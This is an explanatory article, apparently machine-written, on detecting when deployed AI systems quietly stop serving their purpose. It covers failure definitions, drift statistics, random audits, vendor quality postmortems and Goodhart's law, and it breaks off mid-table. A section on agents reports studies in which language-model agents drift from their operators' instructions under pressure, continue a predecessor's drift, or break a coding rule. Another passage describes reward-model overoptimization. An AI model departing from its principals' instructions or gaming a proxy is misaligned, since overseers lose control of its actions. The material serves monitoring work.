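# Detecting when a deployed AI system has quietly stopped serving its purpose

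## What it means for a working system to stop serving its purpose

Organizations use AI systems to get a result, such as fewer missed diagnoses or faster repairs. In a *quiet failure*, a system runs normally and raises no alarm but no longer contributes to that result, and this can go on for a long time. Its servers respond, it passes its technical checks, staff open it every morning, and no alert goes off because everything the organization monitors looks normal. Meanwhile, the organization keeps paying for the system and relying on it. Research on why information systems succeed or fail is relevant to this problem, as are the management practice of checking that promised benefits arrive and a newer literature on monitoring AI after release.

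An AI system here is software that produces predictions, decisions or text from patterns it has learned from data. It is deployed once an organization has put it into at least partial working operation, the definition used in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST. The system's *purpose* is the result the organization wants from it in the world. Its *task* is what the software does, such as ranking job applications or answering questions. Its *measure* is the number people use to judge it. While a system is doing well, the three tend to move together, and people easily talk as if they were the same thing.

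An invented example shows how they separate. A broadband company receives 10,000 fault reports a month and puts a chat assistant in front of its human agents. The purpose is to get more customers' connections working again, so that fewer of them leave. The task is to answer typed questions. The measure is the deflection rate, the share of conversations that end without a human agent, which Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, give as a typical measure for systems that generate text. During the first year the company switches to a new router, while the assistant goes on giving instructions for the old one. (Gradual change of this sort, in a system or in what surrounds it, is known as drift.)

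| | Before launch | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations that end without an agent | – | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Deflection rate | – | 60% | 70% |
| Repairs with the assistant alone | – | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Repairs with an agent | 8,000 | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| Total repairs | 8,000 | 8,200 | 5,900 |

A conversation also ends without an agent when the customer gives up, and by the end of the year half of the 7,000 have done so. These conversations raise the deflection rate, so a manager who watches it sees a good system getting better. The assistant still performs its task of answering every question promptly and in clear English, but total repairs have fallen by more than a quarter.

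To find this out, the company needs three things that the chat software does not supply. The first is *ground truth*, the correct answer or real outcome used to check a system's output. Here, that means whether the connection works again, which the company can learn by testing the line or phoning the customer. The second is a *baseline*, the recorded level of performance used to judge later results, which here is the 8,000 repairs a month that agents managed on their own. The third is a *comparison group*, cases handled without the system, used to estimate what would have happened without it. The company needs this group because faults might have become harder to fix over the year. Suppose it sends another 500 customers, picked at random, straight to agents, who fix 400 of the faults. That is 80%, the same as before the launch, compared with 59% for customers who started with the assistant,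 so harder faults cannot explain the gap.

### Older definitions of failure

Information systems researchers, who study how organizations use computers, have been trying to define failure since about 1970. Much of the later work starts from four kinds that Lyytinen and Hirschheim named in 1987. *Recover from information system failure*, by Sarosa and Zowghi, lists them side by side. *Correspondence failure* is a mismatch between a system's objectives and what an evaluation finds. *Process failure* means that a development project produces nothing workable, or overruns its budget or schedule. *Interaction failure* means that people hardly use the system, or have major problems when they do. *Expectation failure* means that the system cannot meet the expectations of a particular group of stakeholders. Some later authors treat expectation failure as the general heading, and a table in *Research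 on Information Systems Failures and Successes*, by Dwivedi, Wastell and colleagues (2015), places the other three under it.

How well do these fit a system that everyone uses and that helps nobody? The broadband assistant is close to such a system, and becomes one if we assume that the company spends whatever it saves on agents' wages on discounts for customers who threaten to leave. There was no process failure, since the assistant arrived on time and within budget. There is no obvious interaction failure either, since it has 10,000 conversations a month. Customers who give up halfway are having major problems with the system, but the usage log records each of them as one more completed conversation.

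Correspondence failure is more promising, but it depends on how the company worded the objective. If the company wrote "repair more connections than agents did alone", the assistant has failed, and a count of repairs can show it. If the company wrote "keep 70% of conversations away from agents", the assistant has just reached its target. Sarosa and Zowghi remark that this kind of failure typically reflects management's view of a system, and managers are most likely to have written the second version. Expectation failure has a similar weakness. The head of support got the drop in calls she or he expected, but the customers did not get the working connection they expected, so whether the assistant is an expectation failure depends on whose expectations count.

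Chris Sauer proposed a narrower definition in 1993. In his model, as Sarosa and Zowghi summarize it, a project organization builds and maintains a system, and the system benefits supporters, who give the organization money and other help. Every system has flaws. When flaws accumulate faster than anyone can correct them at an acceptable cost, supporters get less from the system and may withdraw. The system has failed only when development or operation has ceased and the supporters are dissatisfied. Sauer's main case was Mandata, a personnel system for the Australian Public Service that ran as a project through the 1970s until it was terminated in 1981.

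Defining failure as termination is useful because termination is an event with a date, so people who disagree about everything else can agree that it happened. The definition also keeps researchers from calling every bug a failure. But it means that no system still in operation can be a failure, so it excludes quiet failure, which occurs in systems still in operation. Sauer's *Understanding Support* (September 1993) widened this gap. It dropped his earlier view that people support a system only in exchange for benefits, adding that they may also do so because of standing organizational arrangements or because the system fits their values. It also proposed counting use itself as a primary form of support, which would give the broadband assistant 10,000 acts of support a month.

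Sarosa and Zowghi found a small example of this when they interviewed Indonesian furniture and handicraft firms in the winter of 2003–04. The owner of a stone furniture business had bought a web catalogue to advertise his products. The developer delivered it on time and on budget, and it worked. But no new customers or orders had come in for months. The owner had never updated the catalogue and had forgotten how to reply to emails sent through it. He still planned to keep it and did not mind paying for maintenance (typically 50 to 100 US dollars a year), because he was proud to have a website on his business card.

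Sarosa and Zowghi point out that this is not a failure in Sauer's model, because the supporter kept supporting the system. They class it instead as an interaction failure, because the owner hardly ever used the catalogue for marketing. That label fits only because use was low. It would not fit if he had opened the catalogue every morning to improve the photographs and still had no orders. Expectation failure would not fit either, because the owner told them he had wanted only a catalogue to show at trade exhibitions. The case is also limited because his business was stagnant for other reasons, and a better catalogue might not have sold any more furniture.

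### Four conditions that resemble quiet failure

In an outage the system stops running, so people notice. Rao and colleagues' categories of monitoring separate whether service is consistent from whether the system continues to work as intended. In practice, organizations monitor the first much better. Jönsson and colleagues cite a review which found that most monitoring of deployed models still concentrates on technical metrics such as accuracy and latency (the delay before a response), with business impact underrepresented. A latency alarm will go off during an outage, but it doesn't measure how many broadband lines are repaired.

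On any given day, a system that has stopped working can look identical to one that never worked. Systems that never worked are also common. "Deployed AI systems often do not work", write Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, who complain that debates about ethical AI often skip the prior question of whether a system provides any benefit. Only early records can show which kind an organization has. The broadband company knows that its assistant once helped, if only slightly, because total repairs in the first month came to 8,200 against a baseline of 8,000. Without those two figures, it would know only that 5,900 is disappointing. Engineers can look for what has changed in a system that used to work, but a system that never worked has no earlier state to restore, so it is more useful to ask why the organization bought it.

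Sometimes a system's owners deliberately change its purpose. If the broadband company decides that the assistant should now only take down the details of faults overnight, repairs through the assistant will drop to zero even though nothing has failed. Such a change is not suspicious in itself. Hart and Warne note in *Poles Apart or Bedfellows?* that what stakeholders want from a system may shift as unforeseen benefits and drawbacks emerge. However, a real change of purpose leaves evidence that someone with the authority to make it did so on a particular day and chose a new measure to go with it. If managers first mention a new purpose after the bad figures have arrived, it is more likely an excuse.

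A system may also serve one group's purpose well while harming another group. Monitoring cannot resolve a dispute over who benefits and who is harmed, since all sides may agree on the numbers.

### Whose purpose counts

*A Multiple Narrative Approach to Information Systems Failure* (Bartis and Mitev, 2007) describes a case in which nearly every group wanted something different. In January 2004, a European consumer-goods company, given the name Beta, decided to replace its paper records of working hours with an online system. The law required it to record hours daily and keep the records for five years. After a false start, a new project manager rolled the system out to all 14 locations within a few months, and the project committee reported success to the board.

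Shift planners in the factory had to enter the same hours twice because the system could not store the machine-usage data that the planning staff needed. The sales department went back to its spreadsheets and had one person enter the whole group's hours each week. Factory workers filled in their hours because their pay depended on the system, but salaried managers, whose pay did not, largely ignored it. The vendor, which also ran Beta's payroll, now received the data ready for processing, and its costs fell while the clerks' work doubled. The human resources director had promised the board a working system a year earlier and needed to deliver one. Bartis and Mitev found that the criterion of success was the introduction of the system and the proportion of users enrolled, almost regardless of quality.

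Beta's system never achieved its original goal of ending paper administration, so it was not a quiet failure in the strict sense. It does show how the verdict on a system depends on who judges it and by what measure. The system was a success for the vendor's costs and the director's reputation, even though it had missed its goal. The clerks and shift planners knew this best but had no route to the board. The director decided what reached the agenda of senior meetings, and an evaluation of the system never did.

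It is normal for people to disagree about whether a system is a success, even when nobody is hiding anything. Dwivedi and colleagues describe how developers judge success by technical quality, project managers by time and budget, and executives by financial return, while the common measure for users is use. They cite a software project, studied by Linberg in 1999, that ran 193% over schedule and 419% over budget. Its developers considered it a triumph because the software "worked the way it was intended to work".

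Hart and Warne go further and argue that the purposes of different groups can be incompatible. Their example is a personnel and pay project in a large public organization. It was planned to last nine years and cost about $250 million, but it ended after two and a half years without any working software. The developers wanted one integrated system for the whole organization. Some of the middle and upper managers wanted better support for their own work without changing existing power relationships. An integrated system would have moved control of personnel data to the centre, so no design could have satisfied both groups. The managers supported the project until they saw this, and then worked to destroy it. Hart and Warne inferred what each group wanted from documents, interviews and a questionnaire, and they present these inferences as postulates, but the participants' remarks about vested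 interests and loss of control fit the account well.

The claim that a system no longer serves its purpose is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whose purpose and which one. For quiet failure, the relevant purpose is the one the organization adopted when it decided to deploy the system. Losses to customers or clerks still matter, but their complaint may be that the purpose itself was bad, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

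This assumes that the organization adopted a purpose and wrote it down, which is often untrue. *Fit, Failure, and the House of Horrors* (Sauer, Southon and Dampney, 1997) is a study of a clinical system that the public health service of New South Wales bought under an IT strategy begun in 1989. Hospitals could bid to become pilot sites, and each bid had to include its own business justification. Local health authorities were reluctant while they had to pay two thirds of the cost, but came forward when the state treasury's share rose to 80%, because they could then renew their computers almost for free. One person described the attitude as "we'd better get this money". Because the overall strategy was justified by intangible benefits, bids succeeded with what Sauer and colleagues call "loosely defined business objectives".

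A hospital that never named the result it wanted cannot establish a correspondence failure, because it has no definite objective and had no reason to record a baseline. It can also decide afterwards that whatever the system does was its purpose all along. To prevent this, Jönsson and colleagues propose a "value hypothesis", in which a team states, before building anything, the outcomes it intends, the early signs it can measure and the thresholds that must hold before the next stage. They treat those thresholds as provisional and give the most weight to evidence gathered after deployment, when the system is in use with real customers or patients.

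## What can change after deployment, and what drift alarms miss

A value hypothesis describes conditions at the time a team writes it. Once the system is running, five things can change: its inputs, the relation between those inputs and the outcome, the model, the way people use the system, and the organization's goal. Engineers describe the first two changes with probabilities, where X stands for the inputs, such as the details on an insurance claim, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the claim is fraudulent. *Data drift* is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs the system receives. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), the chance of an outcome given a particular input. All five changes could happen to the broadband assistant.

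| What changes | In the broadband company | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, P(X) | Customers start to ask about a router that is new to the assistant | A statistic that compares new inputs with old ones |
| Relation, P(Y\|X) | A red light used to mean a loose cable and now means a failed update | Outcomes, from line tests or calls to customers |
| Model | The vendor alters the language model behind the assistant | A fixed set of test questions, run every day |
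| Use | Customers learn to type "agent" straight away | Usage logs, and watching people work |
| Goal | The company now cares more about selling upgrades than about repairs | A person who compares today's goal with the written one |

The input statistic is the easiest of these monitors to run, because it needs only data the system already holds, but it is also the most likely to miss an important change. Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers, list drift detection among the open challenges of monitoring.

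### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Banks have long used the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. An analyst first divides the inputs from a reference period into groups, often ten, and notes the share of cases in each group, eᵢ. The analyst then sorts recent inputs into the same groups, which gives new shares aᵢ, and adds up one term for each group:

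PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The two factors in each term are both positive when a group has grown and both negative when it has shrunk, so every term is zero or more, and growth in one group cannot cancel shrinkage in another. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Analysts usually compute the index for one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in the relationship between two variables.

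A hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claims a month. Segment B, claims for phones and laptops, makes up 20% of them, and segment A is everything else. Fraud is 10% in B and 1% in A, so the insurer's model flags every claim in B for investigation and none in A. If B grows to 40% of claims, the population stability index is (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6/0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.20, which would lead many teams to investigate. The investigators now have twice as many claims to check, which their manager will want to know, but if the fraud rates have stayed the same, the model catches 4,000 of 4,600 fraudulent claims, or 87%, up from 71%.

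Other changes in inputs are harmful, as when COVID-19 filled hospitals with patients unlike those a sepsis alert was built for. The index cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones because its formula does not include outcomes.

### Fraud that moves while the inputs stay the same

With the original mix of claims, the fraud rate alone could change, rising from 1% to 3% in segment A and falling from 10% to 2% in segment B. This can happen without any visible change in the claims, because a customer who lies about how a phone broke fills in much the same form as an honest one.

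| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in A and in B | 80,000 and 20,000 | 80,000 and 20,000 |
| Claims flagged (all of B) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent claims in A, all missed | 800 | 2,400 |
| Fraudulent claims in B, all caught | 2,000 | 400 |
| Total fraudulent claims | 2,800 (2.8%) | 2,800 (2.8%) |
| Share of fraud caught | 71% | 14% |

The population stability index is zero, because no group has grown or shrunk. The model flags the same number of claims as before. If it still assigns a 1% risk to every claim in A and a 10% risk to every claim in B, it predicts 2,800 fraudulent claims a month, and that total is still correct. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly, falls only from 81% to 78%, because most claims are honest and most of the honest ones are in A. The model was bought to catch fraud, but it now misses six out of every seven fraudulent claims.

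An error-based detector uses the true outcomes of cases to track how often the model is wrong. One of the simplest is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004. Each time an outcome becomes known, the software updates the model's error rate so far, p, and the standard deviation of that rate, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. It stores p and s from when their sum was lowest, as a baseline for the model's best performance. If p + s later rises above the stored p plus twice the stored s, the software issues a warning. If it rises above the stored p plus three times the stored s, the software declares drift, and engineers can retrain the model on the cases that have come in since the warning.

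For the insurer's model the error rate goes from 18.8% to 22.0%. If the detector has already seen 100,000 outcomes from before the change, it will declare drift after roughly 8,500 new ones, less than three days' worth of claims. (ADWIN, a later method, does not compare against a stored best value. It keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain.)

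These 8,500 outcomes must include claims that the model did not flag, which the insurer pays without investigating. Customers who got away with a false claim will not report it. The insurer could run the detector on flagged claims alone, where the share of false alarms rises from 90% to 98%, and the detector would signal drift after only about 1,100 investigations. However, the manager who receives this drift alarm knows only that investigators used to find 2,000 fraudulent claims a month and now find 400. Fraud may have moved to segment A, or customers may have become more honest. The manager may well choose the second explanation because it is more pleasant, and report that the model has deterred fraud.

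### Checking a few unflagged cases at random

To tell the two explanations apart, the insurer has to investigate a random sample of the claims the model did not flag. Suppose it checks 500 a month, which adds 2.5% to the investigators' work. They would find about 5 fraudulent claims a month before the change and about 15 afterwards. If the true rate were still 1%, they would find 15 or more in only about one month in 4,000.

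Finding 15 frauds in 500 checks suggests that the system missed 2,400 frauds in segment A, but the true figure could plausibly be between 1,300 and 4,000. That puts the share of fraud caught between 9% and 24%, which is precise enough to show a drop from the 71% baseline. Rarer events need larger samples. If fraud in segment A had gone from 0.1% to 0.3%, the insurer would need about 5,000 checks for equally clear evidence. The frequency of checks matters too, and Rao and colleagues list the best interval between them as an open question. With 125 checks a week, the insurer would expect to find one or two frauds in a normal week and three or four in a bad one, so it would still need to combine several weeks of results to be confident.

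Finding out each true outcome costs money. One way to learn more from fewer checks is to check suspicious cases more often and then correct for the uneven sampling. The insurer might investigate one in 20 unflagged claims from a repair shop it distrusts and one in 400 from all the others, then count each fraud it finds as 20 or 400 frauds, respectively. This works as long as every claim has some chance of being selected and the insurer knows that chance.

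A second approach, known as prediction-powered inference, combines an automated judgment on every case with the true outcome for a few. Suppose a language model reads all 80,000 unflagged claims and marks 5% of them as fraudulent. In the random sample of 500, it marks 25, while investigators find that 15 are fraudulent. The model's rate is therefore two percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting this error from the 5% gives an estimate of 3%. If the model's marks agree closely with the investigators' findings claim by claim, the margin of error is smaller than it would be from the 500 checks alone. Otherwise the method adds little precision, but the estimate is still unbiased because the sample is random.

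Some methods need no new outcomes and instead estimate performance from the model's own stated probabilities. They can work well under pure data drift, where the mix of cases changes but the probabilities remain correct. They fail in the fraud example because the model still assigns 10% to segment B and 1% to segment A. From those probabilities, they estimate that the model catches 71% of fraud in the month when it actually catches 14%. Jönsson and colleagues recommend a related safeguard, that a model people depend on for safe triage should give calibrated uncertainty or decline to answer when its inputs shift. This is sensible for unfamiliar inputs, but it would not help in the fraud example because every input there is familiar.

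### Outcomes that arrive late or that the system has altered

Even a well-designed check gives results only after a delay. If an investigation takes three months, the insurer will have decided another 300,000 claims before it learns the outcome of the first ones after the change. By then it will have missed 4,800 more frauds than it would have at the old rates. A lender may wait years to find out which loans go bad. The earliest outcomes can also mislead, because easy cases close quickly. In the first few weeks, the insurer might hear only about frauds that anyone would have spotted.

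While an organization waits for the final outcome, it can track an earlier sign, such as missed payments in the first three months of a loan. This helps only while the sign and the outcome stay related, and that relation can drift too.

Monitoring is harder when people act on a system's output and so change the outcome used to judge it. Imagine software that warns of elevator breakdowns. In one month it flags 100 elevators, 60 of which would break down without repairs. Mechanics visit all 100 and prevent 50 of the breakdowns. The log then shows 100 warnings followed by 10 breakdowns, and a manager who reads it will conclude that 90% of the warnings were false. If the mechanics stop trusting the warnings and no longer visit, 60 of the next 100 flagged elevators break down. The software's recorded precision rises from 10% to 60%, even though its warnings no longer prevent any breakdowns. If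 engineers retrain the model on the first month's log, it will also underestimate the risk of breakdown from worn parts.

Sometimes acting on a prediction makes the outcome impossible to observe. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the only mistakes it can see are loans to people who default. In the insurer's case the solution was to investigate some unflagged claims, and a bank can similarly lend small amounts to a few applicants whom the model would reject. An elevator owner can ask mechanics to record whether the part was worn when they opened the machine, so that this is still known after the repair. If no such check is possible, the remaining option is to withhold the system's advice in some randomly chosen cases, which is acceptable only if a mistake does little harm.

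### When the vendor's system changes

An organization that rents a language model over the internet usually cannot see when the vendor changes something. It can often ask for a particular version, but the vendor can still change the servers and software that run it. In September 2025, Anthropic published a detailed account of such a case involving its language model, Claude. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that three separate bugs had made Claude's answers worse on and off since early August.

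The first bug misrouted some requests to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. From August 5 it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second bug, which began on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Anthropic finished rolling out its fixes on September 18.

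Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics throughout, but these missed the problems users were reporting. McAllister gives several reasons. The evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still complete the task correctly. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory, and nobody had a way to link a burst of complaints to a recent infrastructure change.

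Averages probably made the bug harder to detect. If a misrouted request had succeeded 60% of the time instead of 90%, a bug affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall success rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. But the failures were not evenly spread, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages tended to go there too. Two companies using the same model could have had very different results. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's cloud service the bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

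Users noticed first, and Anthropic thanked them in its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped engineers isolate the bugs. But complaints alone are a poor alarm, so a rise in them is a good reason to run a test but cannot replace one. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered the case notable because such complaints are often unfounded. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic had investigated similar complaints about an earlier Claude model and found no widespread problem.

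Seven months after promising more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve customers, Anthropic had to explain another decline in quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces it to three changes in the product around the model. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On March 26 it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. On April 16 it added an instruction to write less, which hurt the quality of the model's code. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. One evaluation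 showed a 3% drop from the new instruction, but only after engineers ran a broader set.

Unlike the other changes, the one on March 4 worked as planned. Anthropic's tests had found that it slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waiting times, and the company thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Better testing would not have prevented this, because the company had measured the effect correctly but misjudged what its customers wanted the tool for.

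Both episodes suggest that a customer's daily test questions are useful if staff run them through the same product and cloud service they use for work, and if the questions include long tasks with known answers. Short questions sent directly to the model would have missed all three problems of 2026, because none of them affected direct access. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about itself and now wants more of its employees to use the exact version the public gets.

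### Changes in use and in the goal

People can change what they do with a system's output while the system and its inputs stay the same. Suppose the insurer's investigators, tired of false alarms, begin to close flagged claims after two minutes instead of twenty. The model still flags 20,000 claims, and the log still lists every one as handled. The recorded fraud rate in segment B falls, just as it did when the fraud moved, so the insurer can't tell from the rate alone whether fraud has moved again or investigators are missing it. To find the cause, the insurer would need to have a second person reinvestigate some closed claims, or notice how long investigators spent on each one.

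A change in the organization's goal leaves no trace in the system. If the insurer decides that paying honest customers within a day matters more than catching fraud, a model that delays a fifth of all claims becomes an obstacle, whatever share of fraud it catches. No statistic computed from claims can show this, so someone has to reread the original purpose from time to time and ask whether the organization still wants it.

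### Agents that drift from their instructions

A language model can also work as an *agent*, taking many steps on its own towards a goal that its operator has written in the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start. An agent can drift within a single task. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal drift and measures it in a simulated investment firm. The agent managed a portfolio, quarter by quarter, with the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Meanwhile, it received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered the agent to adopt it.

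The simulation made drift easy to measure, because every stock fitted one goal or the other. Arike and colleagues first ran each agent without pressure and recorded what share of its budget went into stocks that fitted its goal. The drift score was how far that share fell under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. They tested four models, with 20 random variations of each run. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

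In a harder test, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while, as a means to an end, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although after the longest ones it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it should have. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. It is also harder to find, because a trade log has no entry for a sale that never happened. The researchers suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behavior. Filling the history with meaningless text of the same length caused much less drift than a real history did, which fits that explanation, but they consider the evidence only suggestive.

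Newer models drifted much less in the same simulation, but some continued the drift of a model they replaced mid-task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift in seven newer models or variants over 30 steps of pressure. They then had each one take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently followed the original goal. In the version with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Asking an agent its goal would therefore have been an unreliable check, although in the earlier experiments the agents' answers had matched their behavior fairly well.

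Both studies used a game with two clear-cut options. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary work, in which three programming agents received 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one setting, the rule favored speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the start, but in all ten by the ninth task. The other two agents mostly followed it. A company that tested GPT-5 mini only on the first task would have found no violations.

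Whether this drift counts as failure depends on what the company wanted. An agent that insists on security checks against its instructions may leave its owner better off. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent was instructed to see insured patients first but pressured to see the sickest first. An agent that drifted there would have been doing what most hospitals want. Drift scores measure how far an agent departs from its written instructions, which can describe its purpose poorly.

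## Proxy measures and how they come apart from the goal

A *proxy measure* is a quantity that people measure or optimize in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The broadband company's deflection rate is a proxy for repairs. Some hospital software uses billing codes as a proxy for sepsis, chatbot companies collect thumbs-up ratings, and the Australian government set savings targets for Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

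There are often good reasons to use a proxy. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) explains that medical researchers use them because the outcome they care about may be rare or years away, which makes a trial large and slow, or may be expensive or unpleasant to measure. Similarly, a broadband company has to wait months to learn whether a customer stays, and phoning people to ask about their connection costs money. Engineers who train a model to predict something have another reason, because they must give it a definite number for every past case, and databases don't record "good health" as a number.

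### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this, which often occur together.

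The *regressional* mechanism occurs whenever a measure is imperfect, because picking the cases with the highest scores also selects for whatever else raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. American hospitals have used software that picks patients for extra care by their expected medical bills. Many of those patients are very ill, but others have high expected bills for some other reason.

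In the *extremal* case, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, pays for programs in which nurses and social workers help patients stay out of hospital. Most of these programs rank patients by predicted risk. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) points out that a comatose patient on a ventilator has high predicted costs, but a social worker can do little for that patient until much later. Someone who has just started on insulin may rank lower and have more to gain.

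*Causal* failures occur when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Companies train chatbots with a reward model, software that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could go wrong. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better, but only because informative answers need more words. A reward model may then learn to favor length, and a chatbot trained with it will write longer answers that are no better.

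The *adversarial* mechanism involves other people with their own goals. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, pays private insurers more for members whose recorded diagnoses make them look sicker. Insurers can therefore earn more by visiting members at home to assess their health, or by searching old medical charts for diagnoses. Paul Jacobs reported in *Health Affairs* in 2024 that both practices increase the amount of recorded illness. Some of the extra diagnoses are no doubt correct, but the consulting firm Milliman (2025) estimated that the government would save $62 billion over ten years if it left the home assessments out of its payment formula.

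A proxy can also fail when nobody is optimizing for it, as the broadband company's deflection rate did through drift. If the manager is pleased with the rising rate and then hides the button that connects customers to an agent, the causal mechanism makes the failure worse.

### What a high score is worth

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that software scores visitors to a company's website by how interested they seem in buying, and sales staff call the top tenth. Let V be a visitor's real value to the company, P the score, and N the noise, meaning everything else that affects the score, such as idle browsing. Measure all three from their averages, and assume that value and noise are independent:

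P = V + N

If V and N have the same distribution, they are interchangeable in the sum P = V + N, so among visitors with a given score, the average V equals the average N. Each average is therefore P/2, so visitors who score 4 points above average are worth, on average, only 2 points more than an ordinary visitor.

When V and N are normally distributed (the familiar bell curve) but differ in variance, the average value of visitors with score P is:

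E[V | P] = P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

With equal variances, this again gives P/2. If the noise variance triples, perhaps because a popular blog sends many people who are only curious, it gives P/4. The table assumes V has a variance of 1.

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the visitors called | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Their average percentile rank | 95th | 95th |
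| Their average real value | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Average value of visitors who score 4 | 2 | 1 |

The visitors whom the sales staff call are now worth 29% less, but a dashboard showing percentile ranks looks the same as before, and one showing raw scores looks better. The wider spread of scores might make an analyst suspicious, but scores would also spread out if visitors' real value had become more varied.

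*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest mechanism to beat, because a company that knows how noisy its scores are can shrink them accordingly. Shrinking the scores corrects the sales forecast but doesn't help the staff find better customers, because dividing every score by four leaves the ranking unchanged.

The result also depends on the kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds that normally distributed noise does only mild damage, since a higher score still means a higher expected value. But if the noise produces extreme values more often than V does (formally, if it follows a power law with a thicker tail), a higher score can mean a lower expected value among the top scores. A few automated programs that load a million pages each would do this to the website, because they would fill the top of the list, above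 the keenest human customers.

### A health score that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a proxy failing in a working system is commercial software that chose patients for a program of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the software using data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

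The program was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. It did this well, and about equally well for Black and White patients, whose later costs averaged $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. An engineer who checked predictions against costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked the score against health instead of cost. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia. This happened because a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Black patients received less care for the same illness, for reasons that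 probably included poverty, distance, distrust and discrimination. The software did not use race as an input, but its accurate predictions of cost reproduced the difference.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

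They also used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in what they predicted, and compared the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
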